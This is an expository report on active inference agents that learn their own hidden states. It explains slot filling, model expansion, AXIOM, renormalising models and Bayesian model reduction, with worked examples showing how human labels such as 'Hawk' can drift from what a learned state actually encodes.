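# Naming the hidden states that active inference agents create as they learn

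## Hidden states, factors and the names people give them

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action from neuroscience that is also used to build artificial agents. An active inference agent works from an explicit probabilistic model of its surroundings. Central to this model are hidden states, which are the possible values of a variable that the agent cannot observe but uses to explain what it does observe. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a heat source, where the sensation of warmth is the observation and the temperature of the source is the hidden state. Researchers usually give hidden states everyday names. However, some agents add, merge and drop hidden states as they learn. The new states are only columns of numbers, and a person has to name them afterwards.

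The name researchers give a hidden state may not fit what the agent learns. *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* (Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated agent that recognises animals. The program holds a table with eight columns, one per animal, and rows for visible features (big or small, gray or colorful, wings or gills). One column is named "Hawk". In the hand-built version the name fits, because the researchers filled in that column to predict a big gray animal with wings. They then blanked some of the columns, showed the program 2,000 animals without identifying them, and let it fill in the blanks. The animals often ended up in different columns from the ones the researchers had in mind, and in some runs the program grouped parrots with hawks. The learning procedure doesn't use the column names, so it doesn't correct them when they no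 longer fit.

### How the agent works

The agent's model is a generative model, which assigns a probability to every combination of hidden states and observations. The agent can use it to predict what it would observe if a given state held, or to infer how probable each state is given an observation. Researchers call these inferred probabilities "beliefs", and the word means no more than that here. Active inference researchers call the environment that actually produces the observations the "generative process". The model is separate from this process and need not match it. Da Costa and colleagues allow that an agent may represent hidden states that do not exist in the outside world.

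In the discrete version of the theory, each variable has a finite list of states and time moves in steps. Four arrays of numbers then make up the model:

- A, the likelihood, holds the probability of each observation given each hidden state. One column of A is the likelihood column of one state: if the animal is a hawk, wings are nearly certain.
- B, the transitions, holds the probability of passing from one hidden state to another, which may depend on the agent's action. A hawk stays a hawk until the trial is over.
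- C, the preferences, scores the observations the agent should seek or avoid. Feedback that "hawk" was the right answer scores high, and feedback that the answer was wrong scores low.
- D, the initial-state prior, holds the probability of each state before the agent has observed anything. With eight equally common animals, the hawk gets one eighth.

The letters are not quite standard. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses a capital C for the prior over paths (the ways a state can change from step to step) and a small c for preferences. In this report, C always means preferences.

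Hidden states are grouped into state factors, each of which is one unobserved variable with its own set of states. Friston and colleagues give an object's location and its class as examples of separate factors. The animal agent has two factors, the animal in view and the agent's own report about it. People name factors too, and a factor's name is more general than a state's because it describes what all the states in the group are alternatives of.

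Inference is the quickest of the agent's operations. In a simplified version with two equally likely animals, a hawk and a sturgeon, the hawk column might give wings a probability of 0.9 and the sturgeon column might give them 0.1. If the agent observes wings, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "hawk" from 0.5 to 0.9.

Learning adds to counts. Behind each likelihood column the program keeps a second column of positive numbers (statisticians call them Dirichlet concentration parameters) that record how often it has inferred a state together with an observation. Dividing each count by the column's total gives the expected probabilities. At the end of a trial the update, as Da Costa and colleagues derive it, is

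new counts = old counts + (observation × inferred probability of each state), summed over the trial.

Suppose the hawk column starts with 9 counts for wings and 1 for gills. The sighting above adds 0.9 to the wings entry of the hawk column and 0.1 to the wings entry of the sturgeon column, so the hawk column's probability of wings rises from 0.900 to about 0.908. If the hawk column had started with 900 and 100 instead, the same sighting would hardly have changed that probability, because each new sighting matters less as a column accumulates counts.

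The agent adds the count to the column for the animal it inferred, even if a different animal was there. If it mistakes a parrot for a hawk, it adds the parrot's colors to the hawk column, and the next parrot will then match that column slightly better.

The agent chooses how to act by forecasting the results of each policy, meaning a possible action or sequence of actions. For each policy it computes an expected free energy, G, which Da Costa and colleagues split into risk plus ambiguity. Risk measures how far the policy's predicted results are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. Policies with a low G get a high probability. In *Tutorial 1*, Heins calculates G for an agent that is in the middle of a three-by-three grid and prefers the square to its right. Moving left has a G of 36.84 and moving right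 has a G of 0, so the agent is almost certain to move right. After acting, the agent receives a new observation from the environment, infers the hidden state and scores its policies again.

### Model evidence and free energy

An agent that can change its set of hidden states needs a way to compare models. The standard measure is model evidence, the probability a model assigns to the observations after averaging over all its unknowns, including hidden states and parameters. A model scores well if it assigns high probability to the actual observations instead of spreading probability across many others that could have occurred.

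For models of any size nobody can compute that average exactly. Active inference therefore uses variational free energy, F, which is never smaller than the negative logarithm of the evidence. Pushing F down pushes up a lower limit on the evidence. Write Q(s) for the agent's approximate beliefs about the hidden states, P(s) for the prior, and o for the observations. Then

F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[log P(o | s)]

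The first term, complexity, measures how far the agent's beliefs had to move from its prior to explain the data. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how much two distributions differ. The second term, accuracy, is the average log probability of the observations under the agent's beliefs. Free energy is therefore complexity minus accuracy. The full version in Da Costa and colleagues also covers beliefs about the parameters and policies, and has the same form.

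The hawk and sturgeon example illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. After seeing wings, an agent that stays at fifty-fifty has zero complexity and an accuracy of −1.20, so F is 1.20. An agent that becomes certain of the hawk has a complexity of 0.69 and an accuracy of −0.11, so F is 0.80. The Bayesian answer of 0.9 has a complexity of 0.37 and an accuracy of −0.33, so F is 0.69. This is the lowest F available, and it equals the negative log of the evidence, since wings had a probability of one half beforehand. In a realistic model the approximation leaves a gap between F and this value, and Da Costa and colleagues point out that the size of the gap is generally unknowable.

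Every quantity in the formula is a probability. The formula contains no names and no term for whether a person could make sense of the states, so it scores a model whose eight states are tidy animals and one whose eight states are odd blends only on complexity and accuracy.

Naming hidden states does not depend on the free energy principle, a general theory of self-organisation that underlies some of active inference's wider ambitions, such as explaining how living things persist. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) treats perception and action as ordinary calculations with a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model of unobserved states that change over time, without needing to appeal to the principle first.

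### Index, content and name

"The hawk state" combines three separate things that do not always occur together, though it is easy to speak of them as one.

A state's index is the number the program uses to refer to it. In Heins's small grid, index 5 is the right-hand square of the middle row, because the code counts squares from zero, row by row. Numbering the squares differently would change the index but not how the agent behaves.

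The content of a hidden state is what the model predicts from the numbers attached to it. The most visible part is the likelihood column, but the transitions also count, because they determine what follows the state and how the agent's actions change it.

The name is the word a person attaches to the index, and it is usually kept outside the agent. In *Active Inference Demo*, Heins uses pymdp, a Python package for simulating active inference agents, to build a simulated rat that looks for cheese on a five-by-seven grid. He recommends keeping lists of strings such as "TOP" and "BOTTOM" because they help with debugging and labelling plots, but the line of code that creates the agent takes only A, B, C, D and a planning length, with no state names. The package also offers a way to attach strings directly to variables and to single indices, which pymdp presents as a more interpretable entry point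 for people building models. This links the names more closely to the numbers, but doesn't ensure that the numbers match what the names mean.

In one check on their hand-built agent, Smith and colleagues flattened the rows for size and color but kept all eight column names. The columns called Hawk, Pigeon, Parrot and Parakeet then predicted wings and nothing more specific. Over 32 trials, the agent was right about "bird" or "fish" every time and never reported a particular species. Anyone reading only the column names would have credited it with eight concepts, when its behavior showed two.

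The worry is much older than active inference. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts a 1976 critique by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that programmers used "wishful mnemonics", such as calling a main loop UNDERSTAND, and then half believed that it understood. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still found it convincing. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, retells another of McDermott's cases, in which a program linked a symbol called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND, though neither symbol had anything inside it. Once the second symbol is renamed G1073, the program no longer seems to understand emotion.

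A likelihood column does better than that on McDermott's test. If the hawk column is renamed G1073, it still predicts a big gray animal with wings, so a name for it can be right or wrong. But the renaming leaves only the column's content, which includes nothing about talons, hunting or mice. A reader who sees the name "Hawk" adds those without noticing.

In a hand-built model, the designer fixes name and content together. Heins's code fills in the rat's arrays by name. It looks up the position of the first cue, finds the matching column and enters the signals that the rat should expect there. Because the code uses the name to place the numbers, the two agree unless there is a bug, but they can still misdescribe the environment. Heins notes that one could build a rat whose model puts the cue on a different square from the environment, in which case "cue location" would correctly name what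 the rat's belief is about, even though the belief is false.

In a learned model, the counts build up first, under a meaningless index, and someone names the state later after looking at the result. The designer had no intended meaning for that column, so we can no longer justify the name by what the designer intended. Anyone who claims that such a model is transparent because people can read its states has to address this problem.

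### Three kinds of change

Friston and colleagues divide what an agent does not know into states, parameters and structure. Each corresponds to a different kind of change, and each kind of change affects a name differently.

Inference changes the probabilities of the states. The agent may assign "hawk" a probability of 0.9, then lower it to 0.1 when it observes gills. The likelihood column for "hawk" stays the same, so the name fits as well as before.

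Learning changes the counts in a hidden state's column, and therefore the state's content, but the state keeps the same index and name. Each update is usually small, so a name can become wrong gradually rather than at any one moment.

Structure learning changes which states and factors exist. An agent may gain a state that has no name yet, merge two named states into one, or lose a state whose name still appears in plotting code. In practice, spare columns make the distinction between structure learning and ordinary learning less clear. The table in the animal simulation has eight columns throughout, and what Smith and colleagues call expansion is the agent starting to use a blank column. The agent updates the table by ordinary counting, but it now uses a state that it lacked before.

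The three also run at different speeds. According to *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), common practice is to infer states after every observation, update parameters after a small batch, revise the structure after a larger one, and simplify the model after still more data. The slower steps need more data to be accurate. They also depend on the results of the faster ones. *Supervised structure learning* (2023) describes model selection as depending on the parameters, which depend on the inferred states. If the agent keeps mistaking parrots for hawks, the mistake affects the counts, which then affect the decision about whether parrots need their own state.

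Naming a learned state raises two questions. The first is how a state that no designer specified comes to mean anything in particular. The second is whether its name stays accurate as the counts keep growing and the states around it are added or removed.

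## How learning adds a state or a factor

Active inference researchers have tried at least four methods for creating a new hidden state. In some, the state starts out almost empty, and in others it starts as a near copy of a single observation. This affects how soon anyone could sensibly name it.

### Filling a spare slot

Smith and colleagues gave their animal-recognition agent spare columns from the start. Each spare column, or slot, gives nearly the same probability to every feature, with a little random noise added. Without the noise, multiple slots would receive identical updates and stay identical. The table never gets a ninth column, so the designers have fixed the maximum number of kinds of animal at eight in advance.

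An empty column can fit an observation better than a learned one because a confident wrong prediction scores worse than a vague one. Each of the three features has two values, and an empty column gives each value a probability of 1/2, so it gives any combination a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one eighth. A column that already describes the animal gives a probability close to 1, so it fits much better. But the agent may see a sturgeon (big, gray, gills) and have no column for it. The hawk column matches the sturgeon's size and color but gives wings a probability near 1, so it gives the sturgeon a probability near zero. The empty column's one eighth is then the highest probability available, and the agent assigns most of the sighting to that column. The column's counts shift toward big, gray and gills, so it fits the next sturgeon better.

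During the 2,000 unlabeled training sightings, all eight animals were equally common. The researchers then switched learning off and reporting on, and tested the agent with 20 sightings of each animal. They repeated each simulation eight times.

| Animals the agent had to learn | Accuracy after 2,000 sightings |
|---|---|
| Sturgeon only | 100%, stable across runs |
| Parakeet and minnow | 98.75% on average |
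| All four birds | 92.5% to 98.8% in six runs, 72.5% in two |
| All eight animals | 81.21% on average, ranging from 68.8% to 91.3% |

With only the sturgeon missing, the agent reached full accuracy after about 50 sightings across all the animals. In each of the two poor runs with four unknown birds, the agent failed to learn one animal. For example, it grouped parrots with hawks because it had learned only that there are large birds.

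The same arithmetic suggests how this can happen. Suppose one column has learned a probability of 0.9 for "big" and 0.9 for "wings", but still has 0.5 for each color. The probability of either a hawk or a parrot under that column is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41, compared with one eighth under an untouched slot. Observations of both birds then keep adding counts to the same column, and the color probabilities stay near 0.5. The resulting state represents large birds, which do exist in this world, but it matches neither of the names the researchers had ready.

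Already knowing the difference between birds and fish helped the agent learn the eight species. It reached 93% to 98% accuracy in seven of eight runs. In the other run, it lumped pigeons and parakeets together as small birds and scored 84.4%. The agent started reporting particular species after roughly 50 to 100 sightings, but its accuracy kept rising for another thousand. So an agent can use a state confidently well before that state matches the species a person would name it after.

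Smith and colleagues also checked that slots stay empty when there is nothing new to learn. They gave the agent seven finished columns and one slot, and showed it only the seven familiar animals for 80 trials. The slot stayed unused. When they showed it a hawk for 20 trials, the agent used the slot and learned the right features. Agents that started with six, five or four known animals didn't use their slots inappropriately either.

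A new animal doesn't always require a new state. In another simulation, the agent had to answer whether an animal could be seen from a distance, which was true only of big, colorful ones. It knew that the answer was yes for whale sharks and no for the other animals it had learned. The researchers then switched learning off and showed it a parrot 20 times. The agent had never seen a parrot and its parrot column was still blank, but it answered correctly every time. Correct answers alone therefore don't show that the agent has a parrot concept.

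Smith and colleagues compare their slots to the placeholders that psychologists think children set up when they hear an unfamiliar word. The resemblance is only partial, because the child starts with a word and later learns its meaning, while the agent fills its slot without any word.

### Comparing a larger model with the present one

Someone has to choose the number of slots in advance. *Supervised structure learning* avoids this by letting the table itself grow. When an observation arrives, the program considers two explanations. Under the present model, the observation came from whichever existing state fits it best. Under the larger model, it came from a state that the agent has never met before. The program compares the two models with a log-odds rule:

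log odds of the larger model = difference in log evidence + difference in log prior

Each difference is the larger model's value minus the current model's, and variational free energy is used in place of the log evidence. If the log odds are above zero, the larger model is more probable.

The second term, the prior, is needed because comparing models on evidence alone assumes that "new" and "seen before" are equally likely at the outset. That is a poor assumption for an experienced agent, which should expect fewer and fewer novelties. The paper treats choosing a model as a kind of action, so it takes the prior from expected free energy, the quantity agents use to score policies. The model with the lower expected free energy gets the higher prior.

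For an agent without preferences, lower expected free energy means higher mutual information between hidden states and observations. Mutual information measures how much knowing the state would reduce uncertainty about the observation. A new state raises it by predicting distinctive observations, but can lower it if its predictions are vague. If the agent has preferences, a model also scores better for accounting for the outcomes the agent prefers, so the agent's goals can influence which states it acquires.

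The published algorithm is stricter than the formula. It first requires the larger model to have better evidence, then separately requires an improvement in expected free energy. A big gain in evidence therefore can't outweigh a small loss of mutual information, although it could under the formula.

The new likelihood column starts with the same small count for every possible observation, 1/16 in the paper's examples. The program then adds 1 to the count for the observation that prompted the expansion. For a pixel that is either black or white, both counts start at 1/16, so black has a probability of 0.5. One black observation raises the black count to 1 1/16 and the probability to 0.94. If the counts had started at 1, the same observation would have raised the probability only to 0.67. With small starting counts, a new state therefore records little more than one case. A name chosen at this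 stage describes that case and may not suit what the agent assigns to the state later.

The program can add a state, a new path for the existing states, or an entire new factor. It considers extra states only for the newest factor, and only while that factor has no path except staying put. Once the program has found some movement in the factor, it considers only a new path or a new factor. When it adds a factor, the earlier ones can no longer gain paths. A state that turns up late therefore can't join the factor where a person would have put it, and the program has to fit it in somewhere else. As a result, the order of the training examples matters, and the boundary between two learned factors partly reflects the search procedure.

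A new factor always starts with two states, because a variable with only one possible value makes no difference to any prediction, and a model can be said to contain any number of such variables already. The paper's analogy of a child learning to read illustrates this. A child who has seen letters in only one font has no use for the idea of a font. When the letters appear in a second font, "font" becomes a variable with two values, the first being the font the child had seen until then. Similarly, the first state of a new factor covers the conditions under which the agent learned its earlier factors, and the second covers the observation that didn't fit. To name the first state, a person has to work out what all those earlier observations had in common, which nobody may have noticed while it never varied.

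### Growing clusters during play

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games from screen pixels and adds hidden states while it plays. The researchers gave it 10,000 steps on each of ten games. Its average reward was higher than that of both BBF and DreamerV3, two deep-learning agents, in six games. It was level with the better of them in two games and lower in the other two.

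AXIOM consists of four mixture models. A mixture model treats each piece of data as coming from one of several clusters, called components, and learns what each component's data look like. The agent has to infer which component produced the data, so each component serves as a hidden state.

- The slot mixture model divides the pixels among object slots. Each object slot describes one object on the screen, including its position, color and size. (It isn't a spare state of the kind that Smith and colleagues used.)
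- The identity mixture model sorts objects into types by their color and shape.
- The transition mixture model holds a stock of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, which all the objects share. Each motion is a linear rule that turns an object's present condition into its next one.
- The recurrent mixture model holds typical situations. A component here might combine an object's location, the type of the nearest object, the agent's action, the reward and the motion that follows.

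All four grow by the same rule. For a new data point y, the program works out how well each existing component predicts it, as an average log probability. It also works out how well an empty component, one that has seen no data, would predict it. The program creates a new component if

best existing score < log p₀(y) + log α

where p₀(y) is the probability density that the empty component gives to y, and α is a growth parameter set by the researchers. Suppose the empty component gives a data point a density of 0.01 and the best existing component gives it 0.004. With α at 1 the threshold is 0.01, so the program adds a component. With α at 0.1 the threshold drops to 0.001, and the program assigns the point to the existing component instead. A larger α therefore produces more states from the same data. The empty component does the job of the flat column in the animal simulation, except that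 the program makes a real one only when it needs it.

The rule is related to the Chinese restaurant process, which statisticians use to cluster data without fixing the number of clusters beforehand. The name comes from an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables, where each new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people sitting there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to α. *AXIOM* calls its rule a deterministic version of this process because the program picks the best-scoring option instead of drawing one at random. Unlike the original process, the rule also limits the number of components in each module, and the comparison above has no term for how many data points a component already has, so it doesn't favor components with more points.

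To add a component, the program finds the data point that the existing components explain worst, meaning the one whose best score is lowest, and centers a new component on it. It then adjusts the components to fit the data, and repeats the process until every point scores above the threshold or it reaches a set number of additions. A new object type thus begins as the color and shape of one particular object and can shift as the agent assigns other objects to it, so a name that fits at first may stop fitting later. The program never updates a motion's rule after creating it, so a correct name for a motion, such as "falling", stays correct.

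In one test the researchers changed the color or the shape of every object halfway through a game. When the shapes changed, AXIOM still recognized the types. When the colors changed, it created new types, because its identity model uses only color and shape, and the color change was large enough to put the objects far from every existing type. It then had to learn again how each type behaved, so its performance dipped and then recovered. A person would probably have recognized the same objects in different colors. The researchers could prevent the dip only by telling the program about possible color changes and having it match the objects by shape alone.

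*AXIOM* describes the model as directly interpretable in human terms such as shape, color and position. That is fair for those features, because the researchers decided which numbers would hold the horizontal position and the amount of red. The description doesn't automatically apply to components such as object type 4. Its average color and size are readable, but whether it means "the ball" or "anything small and white" depends on which objects the agent later assigns to it.

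### Turning repeated patterns into states

*From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2024) introduced renormalising generative models, which build states in layers. Renormalisation comes from physics, where it means describing a system at coarser and coarser scales while keeping the properties of interest. In these models, the lowest states describe small patches of an image. States in the next layer describe combinations of those states, and so on up to a single factor that covers the whole image. In video, the higher states also cover longer stretches of time.

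The original description is compact and leaves a good deal to the accompanying code. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, reconstructed the method and translated the code into Python. In their account the program builds each layer as follows:

1. It groups together variables that tend to change together, as measured by mutual information.
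2. It goes through the patterns that each group displays over time and gives every new pattern the next free number. These numbers are the hidden states.
3. It counts which observations go with each state, and which state follows which. If one state has several different successors, the program uses separate paths to tell them apart.
4. It passes the numbers of the states and paths up to the next layer, which treats them as its own data.

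In their example, a group of two pixels displays (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1) in turn. The program turns this into the state sequence 1, 2, 2, 3. State 2 means only the pattern (0,1), and it is numbered 2 only because that pattern was the second to appear.

Adding another layer makes the states much harder to interpret. Suppose a neighboring pair of pixels goes through states 1, 1, 2, 2 over the same four moments. Leaving paths aside, the next layer receives the combinations (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) and (3,2), and numbers them 1 to 4 because all four are different. State 3 in this layer means "state 2 on the left and state 2 on the right". The two 2s may stand for different things, because each group has its own numbering. To see what state 3 looks like, a person has to trace both numbers back to the pixels.

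Higher states are also harder to interpret because they span time. A higher state specifies both where a lower group starts and which path it then follows. If each layer pairs up successive moments, a state one layer up covers two steps, and a state two layers up covers four. Friston and colleagues therefore interpret the higher states by running the model downwards until it produces images. They also switch between states to see which pixels change. Switching a state near the bottom changes only one part of the image, while switching one near the top can affect every part.

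Some of the states this procedure reveals are easy to describe. From a short video of a dove flapping its wings, the program learned eight top-level states for each wingbeat, with the last leading back to the first. Friston and colleagues call these states events. One can label an event "wings rising" by looking at the frames it generates, though eight events divide a wingbeat more finely than ordinary language does.

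In another example, the states are harder to name. The researchers made a video of a white ball following a chaotic path, calculated from the Lorenz equations (a standard example of chaos), and the program summarized the motion in 64 events. It learned these events from the first 512 images and used the next 512 to learn how the events follow one another. When the researchers later withdrew the video, the model went on producing plausible chaotic motion, so the states captured a good deal about how the ball moves. But people have no everyday words for 64 pieces of a chaotic path, so the best label for each event may be a short clip of what it generates.

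Friston and colleagues justify numbering every distinct pattern by the same standard as *Supervised structure learning*, the mutual information between states and observations, which is as high as it can be if all the columns are different. Zaghw and colleagues point out that the fast procedure builds the states directly from the patterns it finds, without comparing a larger model with a smaller one each time. They describe it as an approximation to the full comparison. Their Python version reproduced the original code's results on the parts they tested, which they note confirms the translation but not the framework itself.

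Two features of the fast procedure affect what its states can mean. First, because real data are often uncertain, the program counts similar patterns as the same state if the distance between them is below a threshold. A looser threshold gives fewer and broader states. Second, the set of states is fixed once construction ends. The finished model interprets an unfamiliar pattern through the states it has, and it gains a new one only if the program runs the construction again. It would represent an unfamiliar bird as a mixture of familiar events, and no new state number would appear to show that a name was missing.

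### What decides whether a state is added

All four methods add states to improve prediction. The animal agent uses a slot when its other columns predict the features badly. The log-odds rule tests whether another state would make the observations more probable and the states more informative about them. AXIOM adds a component when an empty one would have predicted the data better, after adjusting for α. A renormalising model adds a state when it finds a pattern that none of its existing columns reproduces.

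People choose the features, the number of slots, the starting counts, the value of α and the similarity threshold. These choices affect how many states appear and how broad they are, but they don't define what a hawk is. In the experiments with handwritten digits, people supplied the ten digit classes, but the program created the states underneath those classes without labels.

*Supervised structure learning* lists explainability among the advantages of discrete models and attributes it to "equipping discrete states (and paths) with an explicit human-interpretable semantics". Assigning these meanings is a separate step, because the paper's algorithm returns the better model without attaching a meaning to the state it has added.

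## How learning merges, resets and deletes states

If an agent only added states, its model would accumulate unneeded ones. Some would describe a single odd observation, and several might describe the same animal. Learning programs therefore also simplify their models. They merge two states by pooling their counts, reset a state to its flat starting point, or delete a state along with every entry that refers to it. The programs described below make these decisions with some version of Bayesian model reduction, which scores simpler models using the results of a larger one.

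### One fitted model, many simpler ones

Comparing models by fitting each one to the data can be slow. Friston, Parr and Zeidman (2018) note in *Bayesian model reduction* that a single fit can take anywhere from seconds to days. An agent with eight states could drop some but not all of them in 254 ways, so refitting the model for each would often be impractical.

Bayesian model reduction needs only one fit. It applies when the simpler model differs from the full model only in its prior. Changing the prior can effectively remove part of a model. For example, if the prior gives a state almost no chance of occurring, the model behaves as if the state were missing.

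The method follows from Bayes' rule. A model's posterior (the probabilities it gives its parameters after seeing the data) equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by the evidence. The full and simpler models have the same likelihood, so dividing one version of the rule by the other cancels it. Some rearranging then gives

evidence for simpler model ÷ evidence for full model = average of (simpler prior ÷ full prior),

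where the average is over the full model's posterior. The ratio is above one if the data led the full model to parameter values that the simpler model favored from the start.

The observations don't appear in this formula because the posterior already summarizes them. An agent can therefore simplify its model without having stored past observations. But reduction can't add states, because the full model must contain every parameter of the simpler one. The score is also only approximate if the posterior is approximate, as it usually is in active inference.

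For models that learn by counting, the formula needs just four sets of counts:

log evidence gained by simplifying = [ln B(r′) − ln B(r)] − [ln B(a′) − ln B(a)]

- a is the full model's counts before learning.
- a′ is the full model's counts after learning.
- r is the simpler model's counts before learning.
- r′ is the counts that the simpler model would have after learning, which equal a′ + r − a.

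B is the multivariate beta function, which is the product of the gamma functions of all the counts divided by the gamma function of their total. (The gamma function extends factorials to fractions, and for a whole number n it equals (n − 1)!.) The first bracket is the log evidence for the simpler model, and the second is that for the full one. Friston and colleagues arrange the same terms differently and call the result a change in free energy. Their free energy has the opposite sign to the F used earlier, so higher values are better.

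Suppose an agent has two states, hawk and sturgeon, and starts with one count for each, so a = (1, 1). It then infers "hawk" ten times with certainty, which makes a′ = (11, 1). The simpler model starts with one count for the hawk and only 0.001 for the sturgeon. The full model's log evidence is −2.40 and the simpler model's is almost zero, so dropping the sturgeon gains 2.39 nats (units of natural logarithm), which means the data were about 11 times as probable under the simpler model. The full model does worse because it assigned more probability to sturgeons, which never appeared.

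One sturgeon among the ten animals reverses the result. The counts become (10, 2), and the comparison favors the full model by 4.51 nats. However, the agent would end up with the same counts if it saw ten hawks and each time assigned a probability of 0.9 to "hawk" and 0.1 to "sturgeon". The formula uses only the totals, so it supports keeping the state equally in both cases.

### Recovering the right number of animals

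Smith and colleagues tested this kind of reduction on their animal agent. The agent started with eight blank columns and saw between two and seven kinds of animal, 250 times each, in random order. It learned the likelihood columns, and it also learned the initial-state prior, D, by counting how often it inferred each of the eight states. The researchers used the D counts to compare the full model with models that kept only some of the states. Comparing versions of the likelihood table instead would have meant searching many more candidates.

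They ran each condition 100 times. The table shows how often the winning model kept too few animals, the right number, or too many.

| Animals shown | Right number | Too few | Too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 | 39 | 5 |
| 6 | 69 | 9 | 22 |
| 5 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| 3 | 0 | 89 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When the agent ended with fewer states than animals, it had usually learned a concept that was too broad. With seven animals, for example, 31 runs ended with six states, typically because one column represented something like "large bird" and ignored color. With three animals, the agent usually ended with two states, one of them a broad concept such as "colorful fish" that ignored size.

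These broad concepts formed during learning, when the counts built up in a way that left the animals sharing a column. The later reduction step only selected which columns to keep and never combined two of them.

When the agent kept too many states, it had sometimes drawn a distinction that didn't exist. In some runs, it had learned separate types of gray bird that differed only in how often they were large or small. In the condition with one bird and one fish, it instead learned two or three duplicate columns for each animal. The reduction kept them all because each duplicate had collected a share of the sightings. The D counts record only how often the agent used a state, not whether another state makes the same predictions.

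In the earlier test where slots stayed empty, the agent had already learned most of the animals. Here it started with nothing, so several blank columns could compete for the same animal. The duplicates wouldn't have affected its reports much, since an agent with columns like these reports only "bird" or "fish". But anyone who counted the columns would have concluded that it distinguished four or five kinds of animal.

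Smith and colleagues reply that a model need not recover the process that generated the data. They argue that all models are wrong and that the aim is to find the simplest accurate explanation. If one broad concept explains the observations nearly as well as two narrow ones, it may be the better choice. They add that coarser or finer distinctions might also suit an organism better, depending on its resources and what it needs to do.

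That is a reasonable standard for a model used for prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to name the columns "hawk" and "parrot", because a single column for large birds fits neither name. The choice between models was also often close. When the wrong model won with four to seven animals, its average lead over the runner-up was between 0.40 and 1.23 nats, which is odds of roughly 1.5 to 1 to 3.4 to 1. The runner-up often had the right number of animals, but an agent that keeps only the winner has no record that the decision was close.

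The researchers also repeated the test after giving the agent the true likelihood table, so it had to learn only how often each animal appeared. The reduction then found the correct model every time, in every condition. This suggests that the errors came from the learned columns, and the researchers propose letting an agent learn its likelihoods first and its D counts afterwards. However, supplying the true table also settles what each column means, so the perfect score comes from a case in which nobody has to work out the names.

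### Resetting a state or deleting it

Smith and colleagues propose that, after the comparison, the program reset the states that the winning model leaves out. Columns for animals that never appeared will have gained stray counts during learning. Resetting these columns makes their predictions flat again, so that they can be reused as slots.

In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference*, Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues (2026) delete the states instead. They simulated a one-meter aluminum beam and an agent that moves a load along it. The agent tries to bend the beam as much as possible while the way the beam is clamped changes at random. The load's ten possible positions are the ten hidden states of one state factor.

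After 600 steps, the program removes four of the ten positions. It scores all 210 possible choices of four, using counts of how often the load was in each position. As in the hawk and sturgeon example, a state kept in the candidate model starts with a count of 1, and a state dropped from it starts with 0.001. The researchers decided in advance to remove four positions, so the evidence determined only which four.

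To delete a position, the program removes its entry from D, its column from the likelihood table, its row and column from the transitions, and the action that moves the load there. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The agent continued for another 400 steps with the smaller model, and Torzoni and colleagues report that it behaved almost identically.

The agent chooses where to put the load, so a position with few counts is mainly one it seldom chose. A low score therefore doesn't show that the state was a mistake. The four places still exist on the beam, but the agent now has no state for them and no action for putting the load there. If its goal changed and one of those places became the best choice, the agent couldn't use it until someone restored the missing state and action.

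Resetting a state leaves room for something new but keeps the model larger. Deleting the state reduces the computation needed to run the model, but the agent then needs a way to add states if it encounters something the remaining ones can't explain. Deletion, unlike resetting, also changes the indices of any states that came later in the list.

### Removing single links

Reduction can also work within a state's likelihood column. Friston and colleagues describe how to test the link between one hidden state and one observation by setting that link's starting count to zero in the simpler model. If the comparison favors the simpler model, the state remains but its predictions become sharper. For instance, if a hawk column gave gills a small probability, that probability might drop to zero.

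*Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* (Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues, 2022) applied reduction to likelihoods in a simulation of spatial learning. The agent could move within and between several rooms, each with a reward in one location. At the start it didn't know which room it was in or where the rewards were. Unlike the animal agent during its training, this agent chose where to look, so its actions influenced which counts it collected.

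The reduction took place offline, using only what the agent had already learned. Neacsu and colleagues compare it to insight, in which a person suddenly reorganizes what they know without learning new facts. They found that reduction helped the agent's representations reflect the structure of the environment, but they caution that a reorganized model may not suit the environment, depending on whether and how the environment changes.

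Two pairs of rooms had identical layouts, and the learned representations reflected this symmetry. This complicates naming because two rooms with the same layout and reward location can have the same likelihood column, in which case a program that compares only those columns can't distinguish them. A person would still call them two rooms because they are in different places. The model can preserve that difference only through something else, such as the transitions that lead to each room.

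### A merge worked by hand

Removing a state means assuming that it never occurs, and merging two states means assuming that they predict the same observations. Smith and colleagues outline a test for merging but leave it to future work. The program would look for states with similar likelihood columns and pool their counts if this reduces the model's complexity by more than it reduces its accuracy.

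A case with two states and one feature is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose that someone knows which state was present at every sighting, and that each state starts with one count for wings and one for gills. For a state seen with wings w times and with gills g times, the evidence is

w! × g! ÷ (w + g + 1)!

The first state had wings in nine sightings and gills in one, perhaps because of a sensor error. Its evidence is 9! × 1! ÷ 11!, or 1/110. The other state had wings in eight sightings and gills in two, which gives 1/495. If the states stay separate, their combined evidence is the product of these two numbers, and its log is −10.91. Pooling the sightings gives 17 with wings and 3 with gills. The evidence for the merged state is then 17! × 3! ÷ 21!, or 1/23,940, and its log is −10.08. This is higher than −10.91, so the evidence favors merging.

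The table compares this case with two others. The margins come from the unrounded figures.

| Wings and gills seen with each state | Log evidence, separate | Log evidence, pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) and (8, 2) | −10.91 | −10.08 | Merging wins by 0.82 nats |
| (9, 1) and (2, 8) | −10.91 | −15.08 | Separation wins by 4.17 nats |
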